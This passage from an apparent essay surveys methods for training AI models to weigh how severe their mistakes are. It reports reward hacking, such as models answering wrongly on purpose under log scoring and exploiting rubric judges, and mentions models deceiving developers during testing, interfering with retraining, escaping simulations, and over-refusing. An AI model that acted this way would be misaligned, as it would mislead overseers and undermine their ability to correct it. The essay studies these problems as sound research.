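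Hallucination rates may be falling. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate on an updated version of the test among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. This claim needs confirmation because it comes from one news report about an unreleased model, and the update may have changed what the test measures.

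Developers' own claims are often about something other than abstention. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment (*Claude Opus 4.8 prioritises honesty over overconfidence, says Anthropic*, The Indian Express). If independent testers confirm this, it would be an improvement in admitting doubt, but it doesn't show how often the model declines a question it can't answer.

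### Rewarding accurate confidence

"I don't know" is a crude way to express doubt, because it treats a hunch and complete ignorance alike. Damani and colleagues instead had a model give an answer along with its confidence, q, and trained it with the reward

correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared gap, which *CalibraRL* also uses, is known as the Brier score. The reward works out as follows:

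| | Model says it is 20% sure | Model says it is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Wrong answer | −0.04 | −0.81 |

A confident error costs about twenty times as much as a hesitant one.

They prove that a model maximises this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p, the expected reward is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)².

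The second term penalizes misstated confidence and is zero only when q equals p. The remaining term, p², is larger for better answers. A model that states its confidence accurately therefore gains nothing by picking a worse answer whose result it can predict more exactly.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires two facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. In a separate run, they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems.

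To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. A calibration error of 0.10 means confidence was off by 10 percentage points on average. The model had not trained on the "other tests" below.

| Test | Measure | Before training | Binary reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
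| HotpotQA | Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA | Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other tests | Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other tests | Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

In the mathematics run, accuracy on the trained subject was again almost the same with the calibration reward as without it (72.7% against 72.9%), and calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26.

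Training with the binary reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but apparently only because the model got more answers right. After training, it was wrong 37% of the time and its confidence was off by 37 points, as you would expect from a model that always claims to be 100% sure. On the unfamiliar tests, where its accuracy hardly changed, its calibration worsened.

Damani and colleagues' model wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a confidence, so they also tested whether the improvement came from the reward or the analysis. Asking the model trained with a binary reward for the same analysis only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the model with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09, up from 0.03. The analysis helps a little, but most of the improvement comes from the reward.

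An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. A second large model, trained to predict whether the answers were right, did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but it had to be trained and run separately.

A model can also be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 60% of the time and says "60%" after every answer, its calibration error is 0, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the calibration reward improved this ability. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested the same reward and two similar methods, found that the ability got worse during training even as calibration improved. The models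 kept using only a few confidence values, so training had little variety to select from. Teaching them to use a wider range beforehand largely solved the problem.

### When it pays to be wrong

A small change to the formula can train a model to give wrong answers deliberately. If the formula uses only the Brier score and gives no points for correctness, a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and saying it is 0% sure. The points for correctness have to be large enough that trying to answer correctly earns a higher score.

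If a system earns 1 point for a right answer, minus a logarithmic penalty based on its stated confidence q, it can sometimes score better by answering wrongly on purpose. The penalty is ln(1/q) for a right answer and ln(1/(1 − q)) for a wrong one. A right answer given at 1% confidence therefore scores 1 − 4.6 = −3.6, and the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0. When the chance of being right is below about 65%, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward, whereas a deliberate error at almost 0% confidence scores almost 0.

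Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that a model can learn to give up on questions instead of trying to answer them. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a version of HotpotQA with some sources missing. It answered 21% of the hard questions correctly with a binary reward, 20% with Damani and colleagues' reward, and only 2% with the logarithmic score. Its accuracy on easy questions fell by a smaller proportion, from 63% to 20%, so the model was mainly giving up on questions that it was likely to get wrong. By the end of training with the logarithmic score, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

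Limiting the range of the score doesn't help if the score has too much weight in the reward. When Tan and colleagues doubled the weight of the Brier term, the expected reward for an honest attempt with probability p of being correct became p(2p − 1), which is negative for any p below 50%. Accuracy fell to 10% on the hard questions and to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems, but it barely changed on another set, so a model doesn't always find the loophole.

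The follow-up experiments have not yet settled whether calibration rewards work as well in the largest models. Tan and colleagues used models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer, whereas GLM-5.2 has 753 billion. Researchers are still modifying the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning.

### Confidence without severity

The calibration reward gives a model −0.81 for being 90% sure of the wrong release year for a film, and the same score for being 90% sure that a fatal drug dose is safe. It trains p, the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, but leaves out the other part of the caution threshold, C, which is how much harm a wrong answer would do.

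A model that truthfully states its confidence may be giving enough information when a person makes the decision. If it says it is 90% sure, someone settling a bet can accept the answer. But a nurse for whom a wrong answer would do 99 times as much harm as a right one would do good needs 99% confidence, and so should check the dose. The announced threshold of Kalai and colleagues works similarly, since whoever sets the question can demand more certainty about a lift's weight limit than about an acronym.

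The Brier score is least sensitive where caution matters most. Tan and colleagues prove that it belongs to the same mathematical family as the threshold penalty. Damani and colleagues' reward, which uses the Brier score, equals a model's average score on a test that picks a random confidence threshold for each question, and on which the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above that threshold. Low thresholds come up more often than high ones, and only 1% are above 90%. A model that is right 99% of the time but claims 99.99% confidence therefore loses only 0.0001 points per answer on average. But when a mistake does 9,999 times as much harm as a success does good, the difference between 99% and 99.99% determines whether the model should act.

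Another reward from the same family, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid, uses every threshold equally often. It would deduct about 0.036 points per answer from that overconfident model, more than 300 times as much, without giving the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. In their experiments it produced well-calibrated confidence on one set of mathematics problems, but on another it reduced accuracy on the easy questions from 53% to 33%.

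Changing the thresholds doesn't help when a model acts without a person to weigh the consequences. Even if the model accurately estimates how likely it is to be wrong about a dose, it might treat the question like one about a film, because its training never distinguished the two.

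## Can training tell a model how bad a mistake was, and why?

Computer scientists knew how to make a program weigh the harm of its mistakes long before language models existed. The field that studies this, cost-sensitive learning, uses a table called a cost matrix to list how harmful each possible decision would be in each possible situation. Elkan explained in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that the program should pick the decision with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though something improbable were true.

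Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment of x dollars. If the bank approves a fraudulent payment it loses x, and if it approves a legitimate one it earns 0.02x. Refusing a fraud is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, while refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance. If p is the chance of fraud, refusing is better whenever

p > (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x).

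The bank should refuse a $10 payment only if fraud is more than 40% likely, but a $1,000 payment if it is more than 3.8% likely. This is the caution threshold again, with a separate figure for every outcome.

An engineer can train a classifier to treat some mistakes as worse than others by giving some examples more weight. An ordinary classifier acts when its estimated chance that acting is right is above 50%. Elkan proved that raising this threshold to 99% requires giving the examples in which acting would be wrong 99 times their usual weight. But he argued that reweighting has little effect on two standard kinds of classifier. He recommended training the classifier on the data as they are, so that it learns to estimate probabilities, and taking into account how bad each mistake would be only when it makes a decision.

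Elkan's advice means that a model needs to learn only p from its mistakes, as it does from a calibration reward, and someone can supply C afterwards. A bank can supply C because it knows the size of every payment. Nobody has a table of how much harm each wrong sentence from a chatbot would do, so a model that acts by itself has to estimate the harm as well as the probability.

### Fewer mistakes, but no milder

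The usual training for image classifiers treats every wrong label as equally wrong. In *Making Better Mistakes* (2019), Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues compared well-known classifiers from several years of rapid progress. They placed the labels in a family tree of concepts and measured the severity of a mistake by how far up the tree they had to go to find a category containing both the right label and the wrong one. By this measure, confusing two breeds of dog is a milder mistake than confusing a dog with a bus. The newer classifiers made far fewer mistakes than the older ones, but their mistakes were about as severe.

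One of the remedies that Bertinetto and colleagues propose changes the target of training. Normally the right label gets 100% and every other label gets 0%. Their "soft labels" give each label a share proportional to

e^(−βd),

where d is its distance from the right label in the tree and β is a number the engineer chooses. Suppose a photograph shows sunflower oil, the distance to "olive oil" is 0.25 and the distance to "washing-up liquid" is 1. With β = 4, the targets are 72% for sunflower oil, 27% for olive oil and 1% for washing-up liquid, so training pushes the classifier away from washing-up liquid much harder than from olive oil. A smaller β makes more allowance for near misses in the tree, and the engineer may have to accept more mistakes in exchange for milder ones.

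Distance in a hierarchy of concepts is a poor measure of harm. Bertinetto and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should worry less about mistaking a lamppost for a tree than about mistaking a person for a tree. But WordNet, the database of English words behind one of their hierarchies, classes people and trees as organisms and lampposts as artefacts, so distance in WordNet would rank mistaking a person for a tree as the milder mistake. Their method grades mistakes by distance, so it reflects severity only where the more distant mistake is also the more harmful one.

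### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI has tried to grade harm more directly. It used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why this works badly. A cook and an arsonist may both ask how hot oil has to be before it catches fire. A model that can only answer fully or refuse has to refuse the cook in order to refuse the arsonist. Such needless refusals, known as over-refusal, are common in fields where knowledge has both good and bad uses, such as biology and computer security.

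Training on intent also fails in the other direction, because users can hide what they want. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details on igniting a pyrotechnic material when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a prompt asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

OpenAI's newer method, which it used for GPT-5, judges the reply instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how helpful the reply is and another scores how well it keeps to OpenAI's safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A reply that fully complies with the policy gets 1 for safety, a severe or clear-cut violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline violation gets something in between. The reward is

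helpfulness × safety.

A reply can earn points for helpfulness without doing what the user asked, for instance by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. The table gives some invented scores for replies to a question about a dangerous material:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
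| General guidance within the policy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model resembling its o4-mini, identical except for their safety training. It ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the replies. The version trained with safe-completions was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completions version more helpful on 53% of prompts and less helpful on 30%.

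The mistakes that remained were also less harmful. Reviewers gave the version trained with safe-completions the lowest safety rating a third less often. OpenAI also tested its released models on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of the unsafe replies from GPT-5, 14.7% could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the comparison between the two versions of the same model is stronger evidence.

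Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graded reward. Before reinforcement learning, the safe-completion version was also trained on examples in which a model chose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. These examples might have made its mistakes milder without any grading of severity. Some of the gain in helpfulness also follows from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest possible mark.

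Multiplying the two scores also limits how much caution the reward can teach. The reward is lower for severe violations than for minor ones, but it can't fall below 0, so a reply that helps someone start an epidemic scores the same as a useless one. Suppose a detailed reply would earn 1 if it were safe and 0 if it were a severe violation, while general guidance would earn 0.6 either way. A model that maximises its expected reward will give the detailed reply whenever it is more than 60% sure that the reply is safe, whether a mistake would lead to a burglary or an epidemic.

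Researchers have continued to look for replies between compliance and bare refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Credit for partial progress

Developers have more often graded answers by how close they are to correct, mainly so that a model can learn from problems it can't yet solve. With a binary reward, 70% of the steps in the hardest training run that *What Broke & Why* describes didn't change the model.

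Giving credit for each step is one way to grade how close a wrong solution was to being correct. Hunter Lightman and colleagues studied this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), where feedback covers every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. A model that reasons correctly for a page and then writes 41 instead of 14 would lose credit only for the last line. But someone has to label every step, which is expensive.

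*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a newer method that uses a worked solution in place of labels. It breaks the solution into a series of points and rewards each part of an attempt for how much further along the series it gets. An attempt that reaches a later point gets full credit for the earlier points it skipped. Otherwise, a model could score higher by visiting every point than by finding a shortcut. With this rule, the policies that do best under partial credit are exactly those that do best when only the final answer counts.

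Partial credit doesn't always make much difference. In an experiment described in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), researchers trained two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, changing only the reward for the final answer. One version earned credit only for matching the correct answer exactly, while the other earned credit for the words its answer shared with the correct one. When tested on exact matches, the two versions averaged 48.0% and 48.2% across five sets of questions.

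### When partial credit reinforces a mistake

Credit for a nearly right answer can also teach the model to give that answer. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times. Two attempts are right and score 1, one is nearly right and scores 0.8, four are wrong and score 0, and one is harmful and scores −1. The mean reward is 1.8/8, or 0.225. If the training program subtracts the mean and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

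| Attempt | Graded reward | Advantage | Advantage if only right answers score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (two attempts) | 1 | +0.78 | +0.75 |
| Nearly right | 0.8 | +0.58 | −0.25 |
| Wrong (four attempts) | 0 | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| Harmful | −1 | −1.23 | −0.25 |

With grading, the harmful attempt counts about five times as heavily as an ordinary wrong one, as one would hope. But training now also makes the nearly right attempt more likely, even though it is still a mistake. That attempt gets about three quarters of the push that a right answer gets. (Dividing by the standard deviation would give it +0.90.) Training makes it less likely only when the average reward rises above 0.8.

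Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that this effect can hold up learning for an arbitrarily long time. In their analysis, the score of an answer changes at a rate equal to

probability × advantage,

so a common answer with a small advantage can gain faster than a rare answer with a larger one. They use rewards of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else. Suppose the model starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time. The average reward is −0.44, so the advantages are 1.44 and 1.24, and the rates are 0.0144 and 0.372. The mediocre answer's score rises about 26 times as fast, and it takes probability from the best answer as well as from the bad ones.

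Once the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time, training hardly changes it. If it gives that answer 99% of the time and the best answer 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will be mediocre 92% of the time, and GRPO will make no update. If the mediocre answer had scored −1 from the start, only the best answer would have scored above average, and training would have moved the model straight towards it.

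Shang and colleagues found the same problem in a real language model. They trained two versions of Qwen3-1.7B on requests with two constraints each; one constraint, for example, was that the reply must begin with a verb. One version earned half a point for each constraint it met, and the other earned a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the version with partial credit could learn the easy one and neglect the hard one, while the all-or-nothing version learned both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both versions generally did well.

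The theorem relies on a simplified model, and its conclusion depends on how much the two answers have in common. Learning the mediocre answer doesn't help the model find the best one if they have nothing in common, but it need not hinder the model if they are similar. For example, a reply that says to turn off the heat under burning oil could easily develop into one that also says to cover the pan. Shang and colleagues also saw cases in which partial credit taught a model both constraints but the all-or-nothing reward did not.

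A reward can therefore give the right answer the highest score and still train a model poorly. Shang and colleagues point out that changing a reward can slow learning even when the ranking of policies stays the same, so the guarantee for progressive point matching does not rule out a model getting stuck. A binary reward, which premise 5 treats as a defect, is sometimes the better choice for a model that already succeeds occasionally.

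### Scoring guides as rewards

Many questions have no single correct answer to compare a response with, so developers now often use a rubric, a written list of things a good answer should do, and have a second model check each item. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, notes that rubrics can also supplement right-or-wrong marking in mathematics, for example by penalising faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

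Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters in this way on questions about medicine and science. In one version of their method, the reward is

(total weight of the criteria met)/(total weight of all criteria).

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A rubric can also include pitfalls to avoid, which have a weight of 0.9. In another version, the judging model is given the rubric and produces a single overall mark. This version worked best. The model trained with it scored up to 31% higher on a test of medical conversations, and up to 7% higher on multiple-choice science questions, than a model trained on marks given without a rubric.

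The rubric's weights measure how much each item contributes to a good answer, not how bad a mistake is. One of the medical questions is about a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but correcting the problem too quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 units in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, which add up to 5.3 points. A reply that correctly calculated 780 units from the patient's data and recommended giving the full dose would earn 1.7 points, or 32%, while one that only advised asking a specialist would earn nothing.

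Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether the weights and pitfalls helped. With the full rubrics, the model scored 37.2% on the medical test. It scored the same without the pitfalls and slightly higher, 38.8%, without the labels that set the weights. The researchers suggest that the pitfalls, which a language model wrote, may have been too vague, since it takes expertise to foresee how an answer could go badly wrong. This attempt at weighting by severity made no useful difference, though a different attempt might.

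### How models exploit a graded score

A more detailed score gives a model more ways to gain marks without improving. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against one judge, then had three stronger models check that judge's decisions. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose steeply while the stronger judges' scores improved much less. Of the criteria that the model had newly gained credit for, all three stronger judges rejected 39% early in the medical run and 65% by the end. With a more accurate training judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

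The judge's most common error was to accept a reply that met only half of a criterion. If a rubric requires a reply to say "turn off the heat and cover the pan", the judge might accept one that only mentions turning off the heat, even though covering the pan may be what stops the fire from spreading.

Even an accurate judge didn't solve the problem, because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something and less than 9% for avoiding something. The trained model included more, but got no better at avoiding what it should avoid. The three strong judges preferred the trained medical model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

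Mahmoud and colleagues ran each experiment only once and did not test whether a better balance of criteria would fix the problem. Their explanation is plausible, though, and it matters for severity because an expert who can list what a good answer about a drug should contain can hardly list every statement that might kill a patient. The study also casts some doubt on the earlier results of Gunjal and colleagues, because they used GPT-4o-mini both to train their model and to grade it on the medical test. This doubt applies less to their gains on multiple-choice questions.

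Judges have other weaknesses that models can exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true quality of an answer plus a bias, for example towards answers that are long, flatter the reader or contain claims that they are correct. Training can therefore raise the score by increasing the bias, without improving the answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training. These methods make the score harder to exploit, but someone still has to decide which mistakes are serious.

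### Explaining what went wrong

However finely a developer grades it, a single number can't explain a mistake. Programs that run code often can, because they produce error messages such as "division by zero" with the line where it happened. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to train on such messages. Their method uses one model as both student and teacher:

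1. The model attempts a problem.
2. A program tests the attempt and returns an explanation of what failed.
3. The same model rereads its attempt with the explanation in front of it and works out how probable each word now seems.
4. Training moves the original model, which had no explanation, towards these new probabilities.

The advantage of each possible word is

ln(probability with the explanation/probability without it).

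Suppose a model advises someone with a pan of burning oil to "reach for the tap". Before feedback, it gave "tap" a probability of 60% and "lid" 30%. It then reads that water makes burning oil spray across the room, and the probabilities change to 5% and 90%. The advantage of "tap" is −2.48 and that of "lid" is +1.10. The words "reach for the" are about as probable as before, so their advantage is about 0. GRPO would have penalised all these words equally, and it would not have shown that "lid" was the better word.

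On a set of 131 programming problems, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. The method also matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. Correcting individual words explains only part of the improvement. The method still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged the corrections over each attempt, so that every word in an attempt got the same correction.

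The model learned most when it saw both an error message and a correct solution from one of its other attempts. Training on messages alone gave 39.9%, on solutions alone 42.6% and on both 48.3%. People also learn more from an error when someone tells them the right answer. Unlike a binary reward, an explanation can help even a model that has never succeeded. On very hard problems, which the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, training on feedback from its failures found solutions in about a third as many attempts as simply trying again.

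This method works only if the model can interpret the explanation. A model that can't interpret the message "division by zero", for example, can't use it to find its mistake. In tests by Hübotter and colleagues, the method did much better than GRPO with the larger models, only slightly better with small ones, and worse with one that had 1.5 billion parameters.

Other methods have the model try again. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) lets a model revise its answer after a critique, then trains it to give the better answer the first time. *R³L* (2026) has the model reflect on a failed attempt and retry from the point where it went wrong. If one attempt succeeds and the other fails, training changes only the part after they diverge, which protects the sound reasoning that came before.

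Explanations could in principle also tell a model how bad a mistake was. "This would spray burning oil over the user" describes a much worse mistake than "chives suit this soup better than parsley". But, as in pretraining, the size of the correction doesn't depend on the harm. If the model's probability for "parsley" falls from 60% to 5%, the advantage is again −2.48. The experiments with code errors measured whether models made fewer mistakes, so they don't show whether a model becomes more careful after reading that a mistake was dangerous.

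### Lessons kept as text

A model can also use an explanation without any change to its parameters. *GEPA* (2025) improves the written instructions, or prompt, that a system receives at the start of every task. A language model reads records of the system's attempts, including its reasoning and any error messages, and describes what went wrong. It then proposes new instructions, tests them and combines the best. In the paper's comparison with GRPO, which used 24,000 attempts, *GEPA* learned much faster and achieved better final scores. A sentence such as "check the units before calculating" can summarise dozens of failures, while GRPO has to adjust the model a little after each group of attempts.

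What the system has learned then exists only in the prompt, so if the developer deletes a prompt that *GEPA* produced, the improvement is lost. Similarly, when a user corrects a chatbot during a conversation, the correction affects later replies because it is part of the text the model processes, and the model itself is unchanged when the conversation ends.

To make such lessons last, developers can have a system save notes about its failures and read them before later tasks. The system can then learn after deployment, when its parameters usually stay fixed. It can also record directly how serious a mistake was, for instance by writing that a certain command once deleted a customer's data and that it must ask before using that command again. People can read the note, correct it or share it with other systems, which they can't easily do with a change to billions of parameters.

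However, a note helps only if the system finds it at the right moment and acts on it. A search may not turn up a warning about deleting data when the next task involves overwriting a file. As notes accumulate, they also take up more of the limited text that the model can process at once. A wrong diagnosis in a note can keep causing trouble, because the system rereads it before every similar task. Saving notes also doesn't change the model itself, so the caution they provide doesn't carry over to settings where the notes are unavailable.

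A model trained on the notes would no longer need them to apply the lessons. Hübotter and colleagues describe their method as compressing the history of attempts and feedback into the model's parameters. However, later training may weaken the lessons, and changing the parameters can also affect behaviour unrelated to the mistake.

### Learning to become right

Most of these training methods aim to make the first answer right. A model trained on answers it revised after a critique learns to give the revised version immediately, without going through the correction. Another proposal is to train models on sequences that run from a poor answer through its correction to a better one. These could come from successive versions of a single model during training. The hope is that the model would learn to notice and correct its mistakes, and to value doing so as well as being right the first time.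 This would be most useful in unfamiliar situations, where nobody can expect the first answer to be right.

A model trained only to predict these sequences would learn to write the poor answers as well as the corrections, unless the developer left the poor answers out of the updates. Rewarding improvement would be worse. Suppose the reward is the quality of the last answer minus the quality of the first. A model that starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.9 earns 0.7, while one that starts at 0.9 and ends at 0.95 earns only 0.05, so the model would do best by starting badly on purpose. Rewarding only the final answer avoids this incentive, but it gives the model no reason to avoid a bad first attempt. That is acceptable for a draft that nobody has acted on yet, but if the model first tells a user to pour water on burning oil, the user may do it before the model corrects the answer.

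## Do an AI system's lessons from small mistakes carry over to large ones?

A bad first attempt does little harm if someone can correct it before the losses mount up. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls such a situation low-stakes, meaning that people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, so only its average performance over a long period matters. For example, a system that plans a restaurant's menus may suggest too many salads in December if its training data came from the summer, but the developers can collect the complaints and retrain it after only a few poor evenings.

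Premise 4 is unnecessary in such a setting. The system doesn't have to extend its caution to mistakes it has never made, because it can make each new kind of mistake a few times and then learn to stop. Premise 4 matters when a single decision can do great harm, because the system then has to act well in a situation where nobody has ever corrected it.

### How low the stakes must be

Christiano gives a formula for how much a low-stakes system can lose while it learns. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. Compared with a well-behaved system of similar ability, the total loss should grow no faster than

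ρ × k × √T.

The average loss per decision then shrinks in proportion to ρk/√T. If ρ is 1 and k is 10, the average loss is about 0.1 over 10,000 decisions and 0.01 over a million, ignoring a constant factor. But if the loss from a single decision can reach a million, the formula allows an average loss of 10,000 over a million decisions, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

To derive this, Christiano measures each decision by the value lost if the system makes that choice and behaves well from then on. These losses add up to the total loss, so it is enough to find a training method that keeps their sum small. Gradient descent provably does this when the loss function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no false low points to get stuck in. Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, so Christiano relies on informal arguments and on experiments that have fit the theory so far.

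The product ρk is the damage a system can do before anyone retrains it. Developers can reduce ρ by limiting what the system can do, and k by noticing its errors sooner. They also have to make sure it can't interfere with its own retraining, because if it could, k would have no limit.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety, because retraining fixes only the errors that someone recognises. Christiano points out that things could get worse in thousands of tiny steps, none of which people understand well enough to object to.

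### Gradual deployment and its critics

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if this method works on advanced AI, humanity will probably survive. He therefore urges safety researchers to concentrate on the ways the method could fail.

Two reasons why lessons from small mistakes might not carry over to large ones were already well known. AI might improve so suddenly that the first attempt has to succeed, or a system might behave well during testing to deceive its developers. Wentworth adds more ordinary ones. For example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard, so they write programs that fail without reporting it. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive no longer sees it. Wentworth thinks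 training on human ratings has the same effect, because it removes the mistakes that raters notice and favours those they overlook.

People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The generator works perfectly, but he never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb, and using it to generate electricity would never prompt him to ask. In other cases the harm takes too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to last decades to reveal what it did to people.

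These examples show that trial and error can miss a danger, but not how often it will. The quality of feedback is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes restate a problem in a form they can test by experiment. The first system capable of causing a catastrophe may well have to be safe from the start, but developers could still learn something from earlier systems' failures about how to make it safe.

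OpenAI defends gradual deployment in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). The company let some of its staff use a model trained for long tasks, and they saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and began to monitor the model's work from start to finish. It then restored limited access and gave users more control. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, so developers also need close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause a model or return to an earlier one.

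In Christiano's terms, limited access lowers ρ and monitoring lowers k. This is a sound way to deal with failures that monitors can detect, though they would miss one like Wentworth's fusion generator. But some of the learning that OpenAI describes was done by its staff, who now know to expect a certain kind of failure, much as South Korea's government did after MERS. Whether the model itself becomes more careful depends on how far its new training carries over to untested situations.

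### Practising on imaginary catastrophes

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a way to deal with high stakes. It requires a judge who can tell, from a record of what a system observed and did, whether the system made a catastrophic choice. The records can be imaginary, so training can begin before the system has done anything in the real world.

With unlimited computing power, a developer could run the system in every possible situation, add each catastrophe to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until no catastrophes remained. There are far too many situations to do this, so Christiano suggests training a second AI system, an adversary, to find situations in which the first one fails. The first system moves on to a real task only after the adversary has tried a set number of times in a row without finding one.

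The judge labels each record as either catastrophic or not. If this method worked, a system could learn to avoid catastrophes without learning from small mistakes or grading mistakes by severity. The system would still need a sense of proportion for ordinary tasks, but it could simply be forbidden from doing things that must never happen.

The adversary has to be good at finding rare failures, because if it picked situations at random, a system that fails in 1 out of 10,000 would still have a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. The judge also has to recognise catastrophic actions that look harmless. Christiano thinks that for a powerful system, this would take a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system itself. He admits that training against an adversary has serious problems and probably can't work on its own. *Online Learning 2*, a later post on a related method,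 adds that developers can't safely allow failures in a simulation if the system can escape from it.

### Forgetting a disaster

A system that has learned to avoid a disaster can also forget the lesson. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied this in deep Q-networks, the kind of program that had recently learned to play Atari games. Such a network estimates how much reward each possible action will lead to, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It learns from stored experiences, and the usual design keeps only recent ones.

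Early in training, the network has many disasters and learns to avoid them. Uneventful experiences then gradually replace the disasters in the store. With no examples left to correct them, the network's estimates for dangerous situations drift until it takes the dangerous action again.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to show this. A player stands on a hill and moves a small step left or right each turn, with some random slipping. The reward for each turn equals the player's height, between 0 and 1, but a player who goes past the top falls off and dies. The solution is to climb when low and step back when close to the edge. The network learned this quickly, but as training continued it drifted into moving right every time and walked off the hill. In a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a cart, the network kept dropping the pole at a steady rate.

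Making the penalty larger doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty is lost when the experience containing it is removed from the store. A developer can therefore make the reward reflect how severe a mistake is and still end up with a system that ignores severity. These networks needed regular accidents to stay careful, whereas a cook who hasn't burned himself for twenty years still uses a cloth to pick up a hot pan.

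To fix this, Lipton and colleagues added a second network, called a fear model, which predicts the chance that a catastrophe will follow within a few moves. It has its own permanent lists of situations that came just before a catastrophe and situations that didn't, and it trains on equal numbers of each. When the main network learns how good an action is, the program subtracts

λ × F,

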